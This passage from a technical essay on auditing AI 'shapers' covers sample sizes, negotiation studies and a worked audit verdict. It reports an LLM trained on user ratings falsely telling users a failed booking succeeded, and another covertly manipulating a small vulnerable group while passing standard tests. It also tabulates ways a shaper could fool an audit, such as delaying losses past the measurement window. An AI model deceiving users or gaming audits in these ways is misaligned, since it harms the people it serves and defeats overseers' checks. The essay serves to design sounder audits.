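These figures cover precision only. When the margin equals the tolerance, a shaper with no true shortfall passes about half the time. To give it a 95 per cent chance of passing, the auditor has to halve the margin, which takes about 430 pairs with shared seeds under the normal approximation. Each group also needs its own sample. To be 95 per cent confident about ten groups at once, the auditor can allow each only a 0.5 per cent chance of error, which raises the Hoeffding sample size for one mean from 2,400 learners to about 4,240 per group.

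### How a shaper can pass and still fail the learner

Let $B$ be the true baseline and $L$ the learner's true payoff, averaged over the whole relationship and over all the learners the shaper will meet. If the audit records $\hat B$ and $\hat L$ instead, then

$$\text{measured shortfall}-\text{true shortfall}=(\hat B-B)-(\hat L-L)$$

A shaper benefits when the right-hand side is negative, and it can bring that about in four ways:

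| What the shaper does | Error | Measured shortfall | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the baseline | $\hat B<B$ | Too low | Keep controls away from shaped learners |
| Delays losses until measurement has ended | $\hat L>L$ | Too low | Hide the end date and follow learners afterwards |
| Raises a proxy for payoff | $\hat L>L$ | Too low | Measure the payoff itself |
| Behaves well only with learners like those in training | $\hat L>L$ | Too low | Draw learners the developer hasn't seen |

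Shaped learners can lower the baseline if they mix with the controls, because their new habits can reduce the controls' earnings and hide a shortfall, as with the shaper that taught its group to hunt hare. A baseline that restarts from the learner's present state has the same weakness because of the ratchet, in which each restart builds in the losses from earlier shaping.

**Delaying losses.** If an audit stopped halfway, before the unpaid rounds, the free-fall contract would show no shortfall against the fixed contract at 2/3. A shaper that can work out how long an audit lasts could delay the learner's losses until it ends.

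Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. An audit that used ratings as a proxy for users' welfare would have recorded an improvement, even though these users had no ticket.

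Ratings can also miss a loss when nobody is lying. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the stronger Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. When the same item was sold by Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a marketplace with a mean price of about $20. Participants did not notice the loss, and on a seven-point scale they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

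A shaper may treat unfamiliar learners badly because it never learned how to play with them. It may also distinguish between learners and exploit some of them. Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of simulated users in a therapy setting vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

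These users were not learners in the sense used here, but a shaper that treated 2 per cent of its learners this way would be just as hard to catch. Even if each of them lost 2 points, the mean shortfall would be only 0.04 points. A random sample of 100 learners would miss the group 13 per cent of the time. An auditor who suspects that a group is vulnerable should draw many learners from it, then weight them by the group's true share of the population when calculating the overall mean.

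Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. A developer who trains against the auditor's tests may also end up with a model that manipulates more subtly.

### What negotiating language models show

No audit of this kind appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest measurements come from language models bargaining over prices, where walking away gives each side a natural baseline of zero. A deal worth less than zero to either side violates the participation constraint.

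Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models negotiate over the same 600 listings in every pairing and in both roles, for 15,000 negotiations in all. In 200 of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. The models were instructed to refuse such deals. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers still accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers in 9.5 per cent. When o3 sold to itself, the rate was zero. Averaged over all five buyers, GPT-4.1's rate was 2.3 per cent, exactly a fifth of its rate against o3. All its losing sales in these cases were therefore to o3, which is good evidence that the partner mattered.

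Agents also sometimes accept losing deals when their partner is no stronger than they are. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-chain game, across 9,840 negotiations. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, one side agreed to a loss in 19.2 per cent of cases in the weakest tier, 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Most of the losing deals came from buyers who overestimated their expected revenue.

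In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in negotiations over real products, with budgets that sometimes made a sensible deal impossible. Weaker models also tended to break their limits more often, though the results didn't strictly follow model strength. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, at 0.36 per cent, compared with 2.73 per cent for o3 and 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

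| Study | Model | Partner | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | GPT-4.1 as seller | o3 | 11.5% |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash as seller | o3 | 9.5% |
| Bergemann and colleagues | o3 as seller | o3 | 0.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B as seller | All nine models | 7.91% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 as seller | All nine models | 5.75% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 as seller | All nine models | 0.50% |
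| Liang and Xu | GPT-4o-mini, either role | Itself | 36.2% |
| Liang and Xu | Qwen2.5-14B, either role | Itself | 20.0% |
| Liang and Xu | Three top-tier models, either role | Themselves | 0.0% |

The rates are comparable within a study but not between studies, because each one chose different cases and counted losses differently.

Weaker models also got worse prices. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 sales that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, three weaker sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself, and GPT-3.5 received 14.13 per cent less. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more.

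These comparisons keep the strong model and change the weaker one, but testing a payoff floor requires keeping the weaker model and changing its partner. Zhu and colleagues' wider results suggest that the choice of which model to change matters a lot. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, so much of what GPT-3.5 lost as a seller seems to come from its own bargaining, and it would have done badly with almost any buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points.

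Some of Liang and Xu's results do allow the right comparison. The table shows each model's share of the gains from trade when it played the same role against a copy of itself and against another model:

| Model and role | Against a copy | Against another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as buyer | 41.9% | 35.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| GPT-5-mini as seller | 58.1% | 47.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Qwen3-Max as seller | 8.6% | 21.0% (Gemini-3-Pro) |
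| Qwen3-Max as seller | 8.6% | 33.6% (GPT-5.2) |

GPT-5-mini did worse in both roles against a stronger model from the same family. Qwen3-Max, a top-tier model, does very badly when selling to a copy of itself, so it did better against other top-tier buyers. If the floor were the learner's result against its own copy, these buyers would easily meet it while still taking most of the gains.

The models in these tournaments did not update their weights or carry lessons from one negotiation to the next, so their losses came from how they already bargained, not from shaped learning. An agent can also understand the other side without being able to steer it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiate car sales with ten terms, and gave some a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The informed agents identified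 the priorities accurately but didn't reliably benefit. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's outcome improved and the seller's got worse.

Losses during learning can also have other causes. In a separate experiment, Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1, which was not adapting to them or trying to influence them, and part of the improvement disappeared. They attribute this loss to a reward that favoured closing deals.

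To isolate shaping, an experimenter would need to test the weaker model in four conditions, with its learning on or off and with a partner that either shapes or follows $\pi_0$. Suppose that, compared with the $\pi_0$ partner, the shaper lowers the weaker model's payoff by 0.3 per round with learning off and 0.8 with learning on. Then 0.5 of the loss depends on learning and is evidence of shaping, while the remaining 0.3 is ordinary bargaining weakness. The floor covers the full 0.8.

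### What average welfare leaves out

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to influence learners and tested it on people. The agent is a mechanism that divides a shared fund among four participants. Each participant $i$ has an endowment $e_i$ and contributes a fraction $\rho_i$ of it. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism pays participant $i$ an amount $p_i$, so the participant's return is $p_i+(1-\rho_i)e_i$.

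Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism to maximize average return while simulated participants learned over ten steps. They then tested it on 236 groups of four people. Each group played one game with equal payouts, then played under two mechanisms in varying order. The trained mechanism produced higher average welfare than the alternatives, both in simulation and with people.

Because the mechanism pays out the whole fund, the average return is

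$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[p_i+(1-\rho_i)e_i\big]=\frac14\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4} e_i+0.6\sum_{i=1}^{4}\rho_ie_i\Big)$$

The individual payments have dropped out. Average welfare measures how much people contributed, and contains no information about who received the money. The endowments in the human study were 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If everyone contributed everything, two of the simple rules that Balaguer and colleagues used for comparison would give:

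| Endowment | Equal payouts | Payouts in proportion to contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| **Average** | **0.88** | **0.88** |

A participant can always keep their endowment by contributing nothing. Compared with doing that, the richest participant ends up 0.12 short under equal payouts, while nobody ends up short under proportional payouts. Such cases can't be told apart from the published averages. Testing a payoff floor would require the return for each endowment, compared with what the same kind of participant earned without the trained mechanism.

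Dropouts may also have biased the results. When someone left, the experimenters substituted random actions and later removed those actions from the analysis, which excluded 39 per cent of responses. If people who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the remaining average is too high. The random actions also affected the fund for those who stayed. An audit should count everyone it enrolled and report how the verdict would change if those who left had done as badly as possible.

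### A worked verdict

Suppose an auditor tests a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from 0 to 4 and a tolerance of 0.1. The baseline partner is a naive learner, and every learner has a twin. The shaper must pass on average and in each of four groups. The margins use the normal approximation, with 95 per cent confidence across all four groups together. A negative shortfall is a gain.

| Learners | Pairs | Unshaped | Shaped | Mean shortfall | Margin | Lost more than 0.1 |
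|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 600 | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 12% |
| New starting policies | 300 | 1.05 | 1.35 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 31% |
| New algorithm | 200 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 48% |
| Trials ten times as long | 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 67% |

Over all 1,200 pairs, the average learner gains 0.33, with a margin of only 0.03, so the shaper passes on average, but 27 per cent of learners lose more than the tolerance.

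The shaper passes in the first two groups. With the new algorithm, the shortfall could plausibly be from −0.09 to 0.19, so the result is undecided. If the true shortfall is 0.05, the auditor would need a margin below 0.05 to show that the shaper passes, which takes more than 1,600 pairs. In the long trials, even the lowest plausible shortfall, 0.24, is above the tolerance, so the shaper fails there and therefore fails the audit.

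Whether the shaper passes on average also depends on the mix of learners. The other three groups gain an average of 0.40 per learner and the long-trial group loses 0.40, so if more than five in eight relationships are long, the average shortfall exceeds 0.1 too. The developer could reasonably ask for approval limited to the learners and trial lengths in the first two rows, provided that the shaper stops at that length and the follow-up payoffs show no later loss. For longer relationships, the auditor should refuse approval and use the round-by-round payoffs to find out when the losses begin.
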